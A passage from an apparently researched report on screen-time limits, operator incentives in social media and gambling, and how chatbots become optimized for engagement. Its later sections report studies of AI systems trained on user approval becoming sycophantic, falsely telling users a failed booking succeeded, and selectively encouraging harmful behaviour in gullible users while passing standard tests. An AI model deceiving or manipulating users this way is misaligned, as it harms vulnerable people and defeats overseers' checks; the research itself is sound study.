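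Academic prototypes vary widely in strictness. LocknType makes people type an arbitrary string of digits before they can open a distracting app. GoalKeeper lets them set a time goal and locks them out of the phone for longer and longer periods if they exceed it. Lukoff and colleagues review such tools and conclude that stronger enforcement or friction generally reduces screen time more.

A short trial can miss how many people eventually abandon a strict tool. According to *Gradual Interventions*, reactance (resistance to feeling controlled) makes an intervention less effective and less acceptable over time. Suppose a strict tool halves the use of everyone who keeps it, but half of its users soon uninstall it, so the average reduction among everyone who installed it is 25 percent. A milder tool that cuts use by 30 percent and keeps nine users in ten achieves 27 percent. A study that counted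 only the people who kept each tool would wrongly favor the strict one.

People sometimes weaken a tool instead of abandoning it. HabitLab offered interventions of varying difficulty, and its users tended to start with hard ones and gradually move to easier ones, though they expected to return to the hard ones. This looks like naivete. Users who expect to have more willpower next week see little harm in relaxing the tool today, and they can repeat that reasoning every week.

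Too little friction doesn't work either. In an experiment described in *Active nudging towards digital well-being*, participants used built-in iPhone features that they could easily skip, and their old patterns of use began to return after a few days.

Lu and colleagues propose InteractOut, which makes a phone slightly harder to use by interfering with taps and swipes. This friction continues throughout a session, with no separate screen to dismiss. Lukoff and colleagues instead tried to reduce temptation while keeping the useful parts of an app. They built three versions of a YouTube app called SwitchTube. One opened with recommended videos, another with a search box, and the third let users switch between the two.

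In a three-week field test, 46 people who wanted to change their YouTube use tried each version for a week. The version with the switch made them feel more in control and more satisfied, and brought their viewing closer to their goals. For example, they could search for a particular video first and look at recommendations afterwards. This helps the many YouTube users who want to watch different videos rather than fewer. But a week per version is too short to show whether people would drift toward the recommendations, as HabitLab's users drifted toward easier settings. The approach also relies on YouTube's search and recommendations being separate features, whereas a chatbot may provide useful answers and encouragement to keep talking in the same message.

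### Whether the effects last

People can get used to a prompt and learn to dismiss it without thinking. In the Danish trial, participants in all three groups were most likely to close an app on the first day, and the rate then fell and leveled off. But daily use in the waiting and planning groups stayed lower for all four weeks. A prompt that stops a smaller share of attempts to open an app over time can still reduce total use if people make fewer attempts.

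*A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (Haliburton, Grüning et al., 2024) studied one sec over a longer period in ordinary use. Over time, users tried to open the target apps less often and opened them more intentionally. They also took periodic breaks from one sec. When they returned, they quickly recovered from a pattern of overuse, which suggests that the tool still worked but that old habits could return without it. By contrast, participants in the Phone Dashboard study continued to use the apps less for at least six weeks after their payments ended.

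Many people who keep a tool installed effectively switch it off. Peña-Albert, Ingram and colleagues, in *Restoring Engagement in Digital Self-Control Tools Using Nudge Reconfiguration Prompts* (2026), studied Detox, an iPhone app that can block social media for a minute or so after a period of continuous use. Users choose both lengths. Of the 472 people who checked in with Detox every day, the researchers classed 252 as passive because they had disabled blocking or set the threshold too high to trigger it. That label seems too strong for some of them, since 27 to 39 percent of each group still triggered a block on an average day in the week before the experiment.

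The researchers randomly selected 138 of the 252 to receive a single prompt suggesting a one-minute block after ten minutes of use. Sixty-three accepted. Among those who accepted, the average share who triggered a block each day rose from 29.7 to 58.5 percent, while the share in the control group fell from 38.8 to 31.3 percent. The researchers put the gain at 36 percentage points, but this compares people who chose to accept with a control group that wasn't given the choice. Among everyone who saw the prompt, including those who refused, the share rose from about 28 to 36 percent, a gain of roughly 16 points relative to the control group.

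The increase began to fade after about two weeks and had disappeared within a month. It is also unclear what the increase meant for screen time, which the researchers did not measure, because people can trigger more blocks by setting a stricter threshold or by scrolling more. The later decline could mean that people had lost interest in Detox or that they no longer needed it.

Survey answers did not predict who would accept the prompt. Those who accepted and those who refused had reported similar screen-time goals and similar regret about scrolling. Their earlier behavior in the app was a better predictor, as people who later accepted had set thresholds about 22 percent shorter and were less likely to choose "Chill" as their goal for the day. Some of the survey answers were months old, which may have made them less predictive. Still, wanting to use the phone less appears to be a poor guide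 to whether someone will keep a tool switched on.

Trials may overstate how willing people are to keep these tools. Only 8.2 percent of participants dropped out of the Danish trial, but participants received the gift card only if they finished. In the Wellspent trial, 78 percent kept the app during the voluntary third week, but that was a short time in which to tire of it. All of the Detox users had chosen to install the app, yet more than half of the daily users made its main feature largely ineffective.

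According to a summary by Peña-Albert and colleagues, a 2023 meta-analysis by Monge Roffarello and De Russis linked digital self-control tools to lower smartphone use but did not address whether cutting back improves well-being. Only five of the 32 studies in the scoping review *Digital Behavior Change Interventions for Digital Overuse* used friction, and four used blocking or removal.

Developers took part in most of the main studies. Riedel was an author of both papers on one sec, and Grüning is the app's lead scientist. A co-founder of Wellspent helped write the study of that app, and its lead author worked for the company during the trial. Two of the people who built Detox also helped write the study of it. Developers' involvement gives researchers access to detailed usage data, but it also gives some researchers a stake in a favorable result. The Danish trial is more independent because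 a public authority ran it, although Riedel and Grüning collaborated on it.

The measure a developer quotes also matters. The one sec website advertises a 57 percent reduction in "app usage", but the 2023 study measured how often people opened apps. In the Danish trial, the six-second wait reduced the number of sessions by 59 percent but time spent by only 36 percent.

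## Limits run by the operator, and how operators respond to limits

Many apps have operator-run limits, which are time limits or break reminders that the operator designs and controls. TikTok, for example, prompts teenagers to stop after an hour, but it sells more advertising the longer they stay, so it has a reason to make the prompt easy to ignore. When someone else runs the limit, the operator can respond by redesigning the product so that people want to stay longer. The evidence on operator-run limits and on how operators respond to outside limits comes from social media, online gambling and economic theory, and none of it concerns chatbots directly.

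### TikTok's 60-minute limit

In March 2023, TikTok introduced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18. Teenagers who reach it can enter a passcode and keep using the app, according to a CNN story carried by the television station KEYT.

The company's internal test of this limit became public by accident. In October 2024, Kentucky and other American states sued TikTok, alleging that it had designed the app to addict young people. Kentucky's attorney general blacked out the confidential passages in the complaint, but reporters at Kentucky Public Radio could still read them by copying and pasting the text. A judge then sealed the complaint. The news reports *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) and *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* (ABC News) describe the complaint's contents.

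Before the test, teenagers spent about 108.5 minutes a day on TikTok. With the time-limit prompts they spent about 107, a reduction of 1.4 percent.

The limit was low enough to reduce use, unlike many of the limits people chose for themselves in the TikTok experiment by Silverman and colleagues. If teenagers average 108.5 minutes a day, a 60-minute limit that nobody overrode would save at least 48.5 minutes, so the prompts achieved about 3 percent of the possible reduction. The limits in the Phone Dashboard study achieved a much larger share, although those participants were adults who had chosen their own limits. Still, the most likely reason for TikTok's poor result is that users could so easily continue past the limit.

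Kentucky's lawyers say that TikTok judged the limit by three measures, none of which was a reduction in teenagers' screen time. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the limit lowered teenagers' use by more than 10 percent, and an executive approved the limit only on the condition that it had little effect on the company's "core metrics". Allyn and colleagues quote a project manager who wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." Another employee said the goal was to contribute to retention and the number of daily users.

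If this account is right, TikTok capped how much its own tool could reduce use at 10 percent, or about 11 of 108.5 minutes. The Phone Dashboard limits and the Danish trial's waiting and planning prompts all reduced use by more than 10 percent, so any of them would have exceeded the cap if it had worked as well on TikTok.

According to an internal document also quoted in the complaint, minors lack the "executive function to control their screen time", so a limit they can override suits them poorly. TikTok has also promoted videos that encourage people to take a break. One executive called these a good talking point with policymakers but "not altogether effective".

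TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. The public cannot check whether he is right, because the plaintiff selected the passages from documents that remain confidential. A company might also have innocent reasons to review a feature that sharply changes use. The test result is less open to interpretation than the quotations.

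### The European Commission's case against TikTok

The European Commission also found, preliminarily, that TikTok's tools were too weak. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services pose, including to users' mental well-being, and to take effective measures to reduce them. Two years after opening an investigation of TikTok in February 2024, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that the company had failed to do either for its addictive features. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations among these features.

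The Commission said that TikTok's time-management tools did not seem to help people control their use, because they were "easy to dismiss" and added little friction. It also faulted parental controls because parents need time and skill to set them up. The Commission based this view on TikTok's internal data and risk assessments, published research and interviews with experts. It wants TikTok to change its basic design, for instance by switching off infinite scroll after a time and introducing effective breaks, including at night. In *Addictive design on online platforms*, a research note for the European Parliament, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) add that optional controls might not be enough.

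Desmarais reports in *TikTok's 'addictive' design breaches EU law, European Commission says* that TikTok called the European Commission's findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". The company argued that experts disagree on the right approach to screen time, so it offers many tools and lets people decide for themselves. These include a prompt to close the app at night and badges for people who keep to their limits. The Commission's complaint is that the tools don't work, and TikTok's reply mostly shows that they exist. TikTok's own test, if Kentucky reported it correctly, supports the Commission's complaint.

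The case has since moved from the tools to the algorithm. The Commission made a further preliminary finding in July 2026, about the protection of minors, and announced another in November about the "For You" feed. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes how the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Users can press a "not interested" button, but the Commission considers it ineffective. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a metric for recommendations and to give more weight to what users explicitly say they want to see.

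That demand concerns the engagement objective itself. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) quotes a Commission official as saying the investigation was "addressing a business model". TikTok called these findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it already gives users direct control over what they see.

TikTok can still contest all of this before the Commission makes a final decision. The November finding was the fifth preliminary one against the company, and according to the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), far-reaching consequences had yet to follow. A fine could reach 6 percent of annual turnover. Negreiro and Anaç cite a turnover estimate of more than €30 billion for 2025, which would put the maximum fine above €1.8 billion. Barhebréus points out in *Addictive platform design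 under DSA scrutiny* that required design changes could cost TikTok more than the fine, because the company would have to keep its users and advertising revenue without the features that hold people's attention.

The Commission has made similar demands of other companies. In July 2026, it told Meta to remove addictive features from Facebook and Instagram (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026). A planned EU law, the Digital Fairness Act, may add stricter rules.

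### Deposit limits in online gambling

Online gambling has a longer record of this conflict of interest. Gambling companies earn more when customers keep playing, yet many let customers cap their deposits, and some authorities recommend such limits.

Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019), in *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, tested whether it helps to ask people to set one. They worked with a publicly governed gambling company from the Åland Islands, in Finland, and analyzed 4,328 new customers who mainly played online slot machines. The company randomly chose when to ask each of them to set a limit, and the timing made a large difference to how many did so:

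| When the company asked | Customers who set a limit |
|---|---|
| During registration | 45.0% |
| Before the first deposit | 38.8% |
| After the first deposit | 21.9% |
| Never | 6.5% |

But the prompts had no clear effect on how much people lost. Over 90 days, customers were as likely to lose money whether or not the company had asked them to set a limit. Among those who lost money, losses were about 10 percent lower in the prompted groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers found no effect among the most active tenth of customers either.

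One reason may be that many customers gambled too little for a limit to matter much. The typical customer played on only three days, and over a quarter never came back after the first. But in the prompted groups, about half of those who had set a limit reached it at least once, and about a third raised or removed it.

When a customer reached the limit, the company refused the deposit and showed a message with a link for changing the limit. Increases took effect after seven days, which protects people from decisions they make during a losing streak. But the company offered customers a way to weaken the limit just when they most wanted to. Customers could also have gambled on other sites, which the trial did not track.

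The trial also shows why comparing people who set limits with people who don't is misleading. Among customers who received the prompt during registration, those who set a limit and kept it lost less than those who set none. Among customers who received no prompt, those who set a limit lost well over twice as much as those who did not, probably because people who seek out a limit already gamble heavily.

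An operator can also impose a limit that rarely applies. *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling* (Broda, LaPlante and colleagues, 2008) studied the deposit limits that the sports betting company bwin set for its customers. Over two years, only 160 of 47,000 subscribers (0.3 percent) exceeded them. These customers' gambling was slightly worse afterwards, though they may have been in a bad phase anyway.

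Even a strict limit may only send customers elsewhere if it covers a single company. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Swedish government imposed a weekly deposit limit on online gambling. *Effects of a National Preventive Intervention Against Potential COVID-19–Related Gambling Problems* reports a survey of heavy gamblers who had reached that limit at one company. Many said the limit had a good effect on their gambling, and few reported harm. But many also then gambled with other companies, and casino gambling elsewhere was especially common among those at risk of gambling problems.

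In Great Britain, people who register with the GAMSTOP self-exclusion scheme lose access to every licensed gambling site for at least six months and cannot cancel early, so they can't get around the limit by switching to another licensed site. Individual companies have no say in the design of this hard limit. The scheme doesn't cover unlicensed sites, and because it blocks licensed sites entirely, it suits people who want to stop gambling but not those who want to gamble less. Social media and chatbots have no established equivalent. A limit in a phone's operating system comes closest, because it can cover every app on the device, but the user can still switch to a laptop.

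### How addictive a platform chooses to be

In the cases discussed so far, the operator controls the limit. Economic theory can help explain what happens when someone else sets the limit but the operator still controls the product. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models platforms that earn money from users' time and can choose how addictive to make their services.

Each platform first chooses a level of addictiveness, *d*. The user then decides whether to join and how much time, *a*, to spend. A higher *d* makes the service less satisfying overall but makes each additional minute harder to give up. People therefore prefer to join less addictive platforms but spend more time on more addictive ones once they join.

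In one of Ichihashi and Kim's numerical examples, the user's net benefit from a single platform is

1 − e^(−(a − d)) − 0.5a

where the last term is the cost of the time. Suppose *a* is in hours per day. Then *d* acts like a habit that the user has to feed, because the first *d* hours only bring the satisfaction from the service back to zero.

The user continues until another moment on the platform is worth no more than it costs. That happens when e^(−(a − d)) = 0.5, so

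a = d + 0.69

With no addictiveness, the user spends 0.69 hours (42 minutes) a day on the platform and has a net benefit of 0.15. Addictiveness, *d*, increases the time spent and reduces the net benefit to 0.15 − 0.5*d*. A platform without competitors raises *d* to about 0.31, the point where the user is about to leave. The user then spends an hour a day on the platform and has no net benefit.

Suppose the government caps use at 42 minutes a day. The user would spend all 42 minutes on the platform even if it weren't addictive, so the platform gains nothing by raising *d*. Ichihashi and Kim assume that a platform with nothing to gain chooses the version that is better for the user. That assumption is fairly harmless, because the platform would choose that version anyway if addictive features cost anything to build. The user spends 18 minutes less and is better off by 0.15.

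The cap has to be at the right level. In this example, a cap of more than an hour changes nothing, and a cap between 42 minutes and an hour removes only some of the addictiveness. A cap below 42 minutes takes away time the user would have enjoyed.

Competition makes a cap on total time less effective, because two platforms can still use addictiveness to take time from each other. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) gives a similar example, in which Instagram's best policy becomes more addictive when its competitors start serving more addictive content.

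A cap on each platform works better, because a platform then has no way to gain time at the other's expense. Solving Ichihashi and Kim's example for one and two platforms gives these results:

| Arrangement | Addictiveness of each platform | Total use per day | User's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One platform, no cap | 0.31 | 60 minutes | 0 |
| One platform, 42-minute cap | 0 | 42 minutes | 0.15 |
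| Two platforms, no cap | 0.31 | 120 minutes | 0 |
| Two platforms, 42-minute cap on the total | 0.09 | 42 minutes | 0.11 |
| Two platforms, 42-minute cap on each | 0 | 83 minutes | 0.31 |

All of these gains depend on the cap applying to everyone. When Ichihashi and Kim let each of a large number of users choose their own cap, nobody chooses one, because a single person's cap does not change how addictive the platforms are. In the example, someone who stops after 42 minutes while the platform keeps its addictiveness at 0.31 has a net benefit of −0.03, slightly worse than not using the platform at all.

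This conclusion is too pessimistic about individual limits. The model largely leaves out present bias, so its users don't regret how long they stay once they have joined, and a cap helps them only through its effect on the platform. In the Phone Dashboard study, people benefited from their own limits although the apps stayed the same. Even so, the model includes a second benefit, a less addictive product, that people can't get by acting alone.

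In the model, platforms that charge a fixed price and earn nothing from users' time choose zero addictiveness. This does not always make users better off, because the price can exceed what they gain from the better service. Chatbot companies may earn money both from fixed prices and from users' time.

### When few people set limits

In the model, a cap applies to everyone or to nobody. Voluntary limits cover only some users, and a simple example shows how the operator's incentive depends on how many users have them.

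Suppose an operator is considering a design change that would add 20 minutes a day for users without limits and nothing for users who are already at a hard cap. If a share *s* of users are at a cap, the average gain is

20 × (1 − s)

With 5 percent of users capped, the operator gains an average of 19 minutes per user. With 90 percent capped, it gains 2.

The change may also take up engineers' time or drive away users who dislike it. If the operator counts such losses as equal to 5 minutes of use per user, it will go ahead unless at least 75 percent of users are at a hard cap. Below that share, limits protect the people who have them but do little for anyone else.

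Actual uptake tends to be far lower unless someone prompts people to set a limit. In both the first Phone Dashboard survey and the Finnish gambling trial, fewer than 7 percent of people used a limit without being prompted. According to a study cited by Ivanova and colleagues, only 1.2 percent of more than 47,000 customers did on another betting site. The guided setup in the Phone Dashboard study showed that high uptake is possible, but most of the limits people set there were soft, and a limit affects the calculation only if it stops people from staying longer.

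The effect of limits also depends on who sets them. Suppose the change would add 60 minutes a day for the most susceptible tenth of users and about 15.6 minutes for everyone else, which again averages 20. If only that tenth have hard caps, the average gain falls to 14 minutes, so 10 percent uptake removes 30 percent of the operator's gain. The unprompted gamblers who set limits did tend to be heavy losers, which is mildly encouraging, but the students most distracted by their phones were no more likely than others to use Pocket Points.

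### Why soft limits can reward the operator for weakening them

An operator can also gain time by getting people to override soft limits. Suppose that 90 percent of users have a soft limit, that they override it on 30 percent of days, and that they stay for another 40 minutes when they do. Overrides then add 10.8 minutes a day to the average user's time. If the operator can get these users to override on half of all days, the figure rises to 18 minutes, a gain of 7.2. If only 5 percent of users had the limit, the same increase in overrides would gain the operator 0.4 minutes, which is hardly worth the effort.

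As hard limits become more popular, operators therefore gain less from making their products more absorbing. The spread of soft limits instead increases what operators gain from getting people to click through those limits.

An operator that runs the limit can make the override easier. If a phone maker or an independent developer runs it, the operator can instead make staying more attractive. In the earlier late-night example, another hour was worth 1.2 units to the user in the moment, so a prompt that causes 2 units of annoyance would stop them. But if the operator makes the hour just over 0.8 units more enjoyable, perhaps by saving the best video for the moment the limit runs out, the user will override the prompt.

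Operators have plenty of data to help them with this. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) presents a simulator of how people use short-video apps. The researchers built it to find ways to reduce addiction, and used it to identify some that work by recommending more varied videos. They also note that it could help companies keep adult users coming back without burning them out.

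How often companies work on overrides is much less clear. The Kentucky documents, taken at face value, suggest that TikTok was content with a weak limit, but not that it tried to make the limit weaker.

A weak limit can also appeal to the user. *Exploiting Naïveté about Self-Control in the Credit Market* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2010) shows how lenders can profit from borrowers who overestimate their future self-control. The lenders offer loans that are cheap for anyone who repays on schedule but carry large penalties for falling behind. Naive borrowers expect to repay on schedule, so the loan looks like a good deal, but then they put off repayment and pay the penalty. Competition between lenders does not solve the problem, because naive borrowers compare loans by the cheap terms they expect to get.

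Something similar could happen with time limits. The naive late-night user in the earlier example thought 0.4 units of annoyance would be enough to end the chat, when it would really have taken more than 2.7. The operator loses almost nothing by offering a limit that causes 0.4 units, and the user will be glad to have it. A competitor's limit that causes 3 units would stop the user, but someone who expects to need only 0.4 will find it needlessly annoying.

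In credit, the lender profits from the penalty, so Heidhues and Kőszegi find that banning large penalties for small delays can help borrowers. Unlike a lender, an app profits from the extra time, and its penalty for going over the limit is too small. The corresponding rule for apps would require a minimum amount of friction, such as a wait before an override takes effect, as with the seven days in the Finnish gambling trial.

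## How chatbots come to be optimized for engagement

A chatbot can become optimized for engagement when its operator rewards the model for keeping people talking or for replies that users approve of, or compares finished versions and releases the one that brings more people back. The operator's source of revenue can make any of these practices more profitable. Some of the evidence is direct, from operators that have described their own practices or tested them on real users. The rest is inferred from simulations or from what operators stand to gain. Nearly all the evidence concerns chatbots rather than social media.

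### Rewarding conversations that continue

Chai is an app on which people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) explains how Chai's developers made these characters more engaging.

They started with GPT-J, an open language model, and trained it further on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had led to bland replies. To get examples of engaging replies, they took 50 million partial conversations from the app and labeled each reply by what the user did next, rather than paying people to rate them. Under one rule, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least one more message (two in later tests). Under another, it counted if the user did not ask for a different reply.

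A smaller model learned to predict these labels. Such a model is known as a reward model, because developers use its scores to decide which replies to favor. For any possible reply r, it estimated

R(r) = P(r is engaging | r and the conversation so far)

Each time a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted N replies, r₁ to r_N, and the app sent the one with the highest score:

r* = argmax R(rᵢ), for i = 1, …, N

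Chai used best-of-N sampling, which chooses one reply from N drafts, and usually set N to 4. This method optimizes for engagement only through that choice and leaves the chatbot unchanged.

A small increase in the chance that a user answers each reply can make conversations considerably longer. If a user answers each reply with probability p, the average conversation has 1/(1 − p) user messages, which is 10 when p is 0.9. One of Chai's reward models made conversations 23.6 percent longer, an increase that would only require p to rise from 0.9 to about 0.92.

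That result comes from a 30-day test in which separate groups of new users got either the plain chatbot or a version using one of three reward models. Retention here means the share of users active on day 30, and the changes are relative to the plain chatbot.

| The reward model favored replies after which users | Conversation length | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Continued the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
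| Did not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Did both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that lengthened conversations most improved retention the least. Keeping someone in a conversation and bringing them back the next day are evidently different goals, and an operator can pursue either. In other tests, conversations became up to 70 percent longer.

This is direct evidence that rewarding engagement increases it, at least on a companion app. It does not show whether users were better off, because the researchers did not ask whether the extra conversation was worth the time. They assumed that people talk longer and return more often when they find the replies captivating.

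The same experiments offer rare evidence on friction in chatbots. Delaying each reply by one second made conversations 3 percent shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6 percent shorter. Users did not choose these delays, and the researchers did not follow users for long. Still, the result suggests that a short wait can matter during a chat as well as before someone opens an app.

Meta has since built engagement into the training of the model itself. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people can create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's stated goal was to improve the "breadth" and "depth" of engagement. Breadth is the average share of a test period in which users were active, and depth is the total engagement of those who were active at all.

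Annotators picked the more engaging of two replies, and a reward model was trained to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then repeatedly adjusted the chatbot to make replies that the reward model scored highly more likely. Users' behavior played a smaller role. Other models predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and their scores helped select examples for an earlier stage of training.

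The team kept these predictions out of reinforcement learning because the chatbot could have learned to score well without becoming more engaging. For instance, users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries and flattery are common, so a chatbot rewarded for thumbs-ups would tend to flatter people more.

After the public launch in July 2024, Meta compared each of eight new versions of its chatbot with the existing one in a seven-day A/B test, which assigns users to versions at random. Seven of the eight increased engagement, by up to 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth. The other version reduced depth by 2.9 percent, despite an unusually high score from the reward model. The team concluded that it had trained too hard toward an imperfect score, and it set a lower ceiling on that score for later versions. The ceiling guards against errors in the score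 that could reduce engagement, but it does not keep users from spending more time than they want to.

Some of the gains may reflect a better product. Over the first eight versions, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6 to 5.8 percent, which users presumably liked.

An operator can even optimize for engagement without training a model. *SAGE* (2026) describes a method for improving a chatbot's system prompt, the written instructions it receives before every conversation. The researchers applied it to Ash, a mental health support chatbot, and compared prompts mainly by how many users returned the next day. They argue that operators can measure retention automatically, whereas clinical questionnaires burden users and many people don't complete them. They also cite evidence that Ash's more engaged users saw larger improvements in depression, but this is an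 association, and people may also keep using a chatbot because they are already getting better. Returning to a support chatbot every day could mean that it is helping or that the person has come to depend on it.

### Rewarding replies that users like

Operators of general assistants such as ChatGPT have said less about rewarding engagement, but OpenAI has acknowledged rewarding approval. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

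OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the update had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

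This is direct evidence that OpenAI rewarded approval. The link to sycophancy comes from the company's own early assessment. Several things changed at once, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. Neither explanation includes OpenAI rewarding the model for longer conversations.

Ratings also favor what people want in the moment. If the late-night user rated the chat while still in it, the rating would probably reflect the wish to stay, not the plan to go to bed. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which could correct this if it asks people later how they feel about their use, but not if it counts how often they return.

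Approval and engagement can also move in opposite directions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's AI assistant to get more "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. They chose these reactions partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to return in their second week.

The most strongly trained version received 28 percent more heart reactions in a live test. The gain came mostly from a more cheerful tone and was largest in emotional conversations, such as role-play, relationship support and companionship. But because users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, the model also learned to say goodbye. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 percent, and some of these replies came when the user had shown no wish to leave. It also asked about half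 as many follow-up questions. The reward was chosen for its link to retention, but it made the chatbot quicker to end conversations. Flattery alone therefore doesn't prove that an operator is trying to keep people talking.

A more serious possibility is that training on user approval harms a small group of users without the harm showing up in averages. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small language model that already had safety training and put it through repeated rounds of conversation, feedback and further training. Another language model played the users and rated each reply.

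In the first experiments, harmful replies could win the approval of every simulated user. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use when users wanted to hear that it was fine. In another scenario, the model had to book travel with a tool that always failed, and it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then made the therapy-style conversations more realistic by having only 2 percent of users respond well to harmful encouragement. These users' background descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognize them and encouraged their harmful behavior, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

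A chatbot trained on approval from its users can learn to win over different users in different ways, because a user's messages reveal a good deal about the user. This risk is mostly absent when the approval comes from paid annotators. The model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will score its reply, so it can only learn what works on annotators in general.

Filtering the training data helped in some scenarios, but not reliably. In the booking scenario, when another model screened out bad conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking but began talking users out of making one.

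Applying this evidence to real products requires inference. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated feedback does not represent users in general, and argue only that a small minority might plausibly behave this way. The two percent of simulated users are also easier to identify when they come with revealing descriptions, although the result held when the descriptions did not call them gullible. If something similar happens in practice, average satisfaction scores would not show it, and the users who most need a limit could be getting quite different replies from everyone else.

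### Choosing the version that brings people back

A company can optimize for engagement even if engagement is never part of the training reward. Suppose a developer trains four versions of a chatbot purely for accuracy, and they happen to differ in tone. In a test, 50, 51, 52 and 54 percent of users return the next day, and the developer releases the version with the highest return rate. This applies Chai's method of choosing among four replies to whole models. If the developer does the same with every update, the chatbot could become steadily warmer or more flattering without anyone asking for that.

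The New York Times reported in November 2025 that OpenAI had chosen between versions of ChatGPT in this way. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) compare the company's changes to turning a dial that inadvertently destabilized some users' minds in the republished article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. According to a summary by the news site The Decoder, daily and weekly return rates had become the key measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

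The Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes its reporting on the sycophantic model of spring 2025. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model, but the company overruled them after A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The Times described the model as "too eager to keep the conversation going".

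OpenAI's second explanation supports part of this account. The company said it looks at ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns" in its A/B tests. It also said some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but it released the update anyway because the users who tried it had responded well. The explanation is direct evidence that OpenAI considers usage when comparing versions, but the claim that return rates decided the release rests on the newspaper's interviews.

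In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote, "Our goal isn't to hold your attention". It said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people have done what they came to do. But it said it also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful.

These statements are compatible with the newspaper's report, because a company can ignore how many minutes people spend with a chatbot and still select for return visits. OpenAI's reason for counting return visits is partly right, since people do go back to things that help them. But a return rate doesn't distinguish someone who asks for a recipe every evening from someone who can't get through an evening without the chatbot.

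Chai's second reward model raised retention by a quarter but barely lengthened conversations. A cap on session length would do little against a chatbot like that, because the extra use comes from more visits. A delay before opening the app, or a limit on days or visits, would address this better.

### Subscriptions and advertising

Operators pay for the computing power behind every reply, so on a subscription with a fixed monthly price, a heavy user is less profitable than a light one. This cost can restrain engagement, as it did in a small way at Chai. Generating 16 drafts of each reply instead of four would have lengthened conversations by about another 14 percent, but the company stayed with four, partly because each extra draft adds to the cost.

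Subscriptions do not remove the incentive entirely, because the operator needs people to renew. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and an hour of chat costs the operator 20 cents. A user who chats for 20 hours a month brings in $16 after computing costs, and one who chats for 40 hours brings in $12. But if the light user has a 60 percent chance of renewing each month and the heavy user has a 90 percent chance, the light user stays for an average of 2.5 months and brings in $40 in total, while the heavy user stays for an average of ten months and brings in $120. The operator would earn even more from a user who renews just as reliably but chats less, so its profit comes from users' attachment to the product, and long hours are a side effect.

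This is less reassuring than Ichihashi and Kim's result for platforms that charge a fixed price. In their model, users join only if they expect to benefit, but a subscriber who has grown attached to a companion chatbot may renew for other reasons.

Offering a free product with a paid tier gives companies a stronger incentive to increase use, because heavy use can push people toward paying. For *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues interviewed people who considered themselves to be in romantic relationships with AI. Some described chatbots that started arguments, for example by accusing the user of not really loving them. One said that during arguments, "the free conversation limit gets used up really quickly", after which the user has to pay. The researchers infer the commercial motive from this pattern, but the interviews do not show that any company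 designed its chatbot to start arguments.

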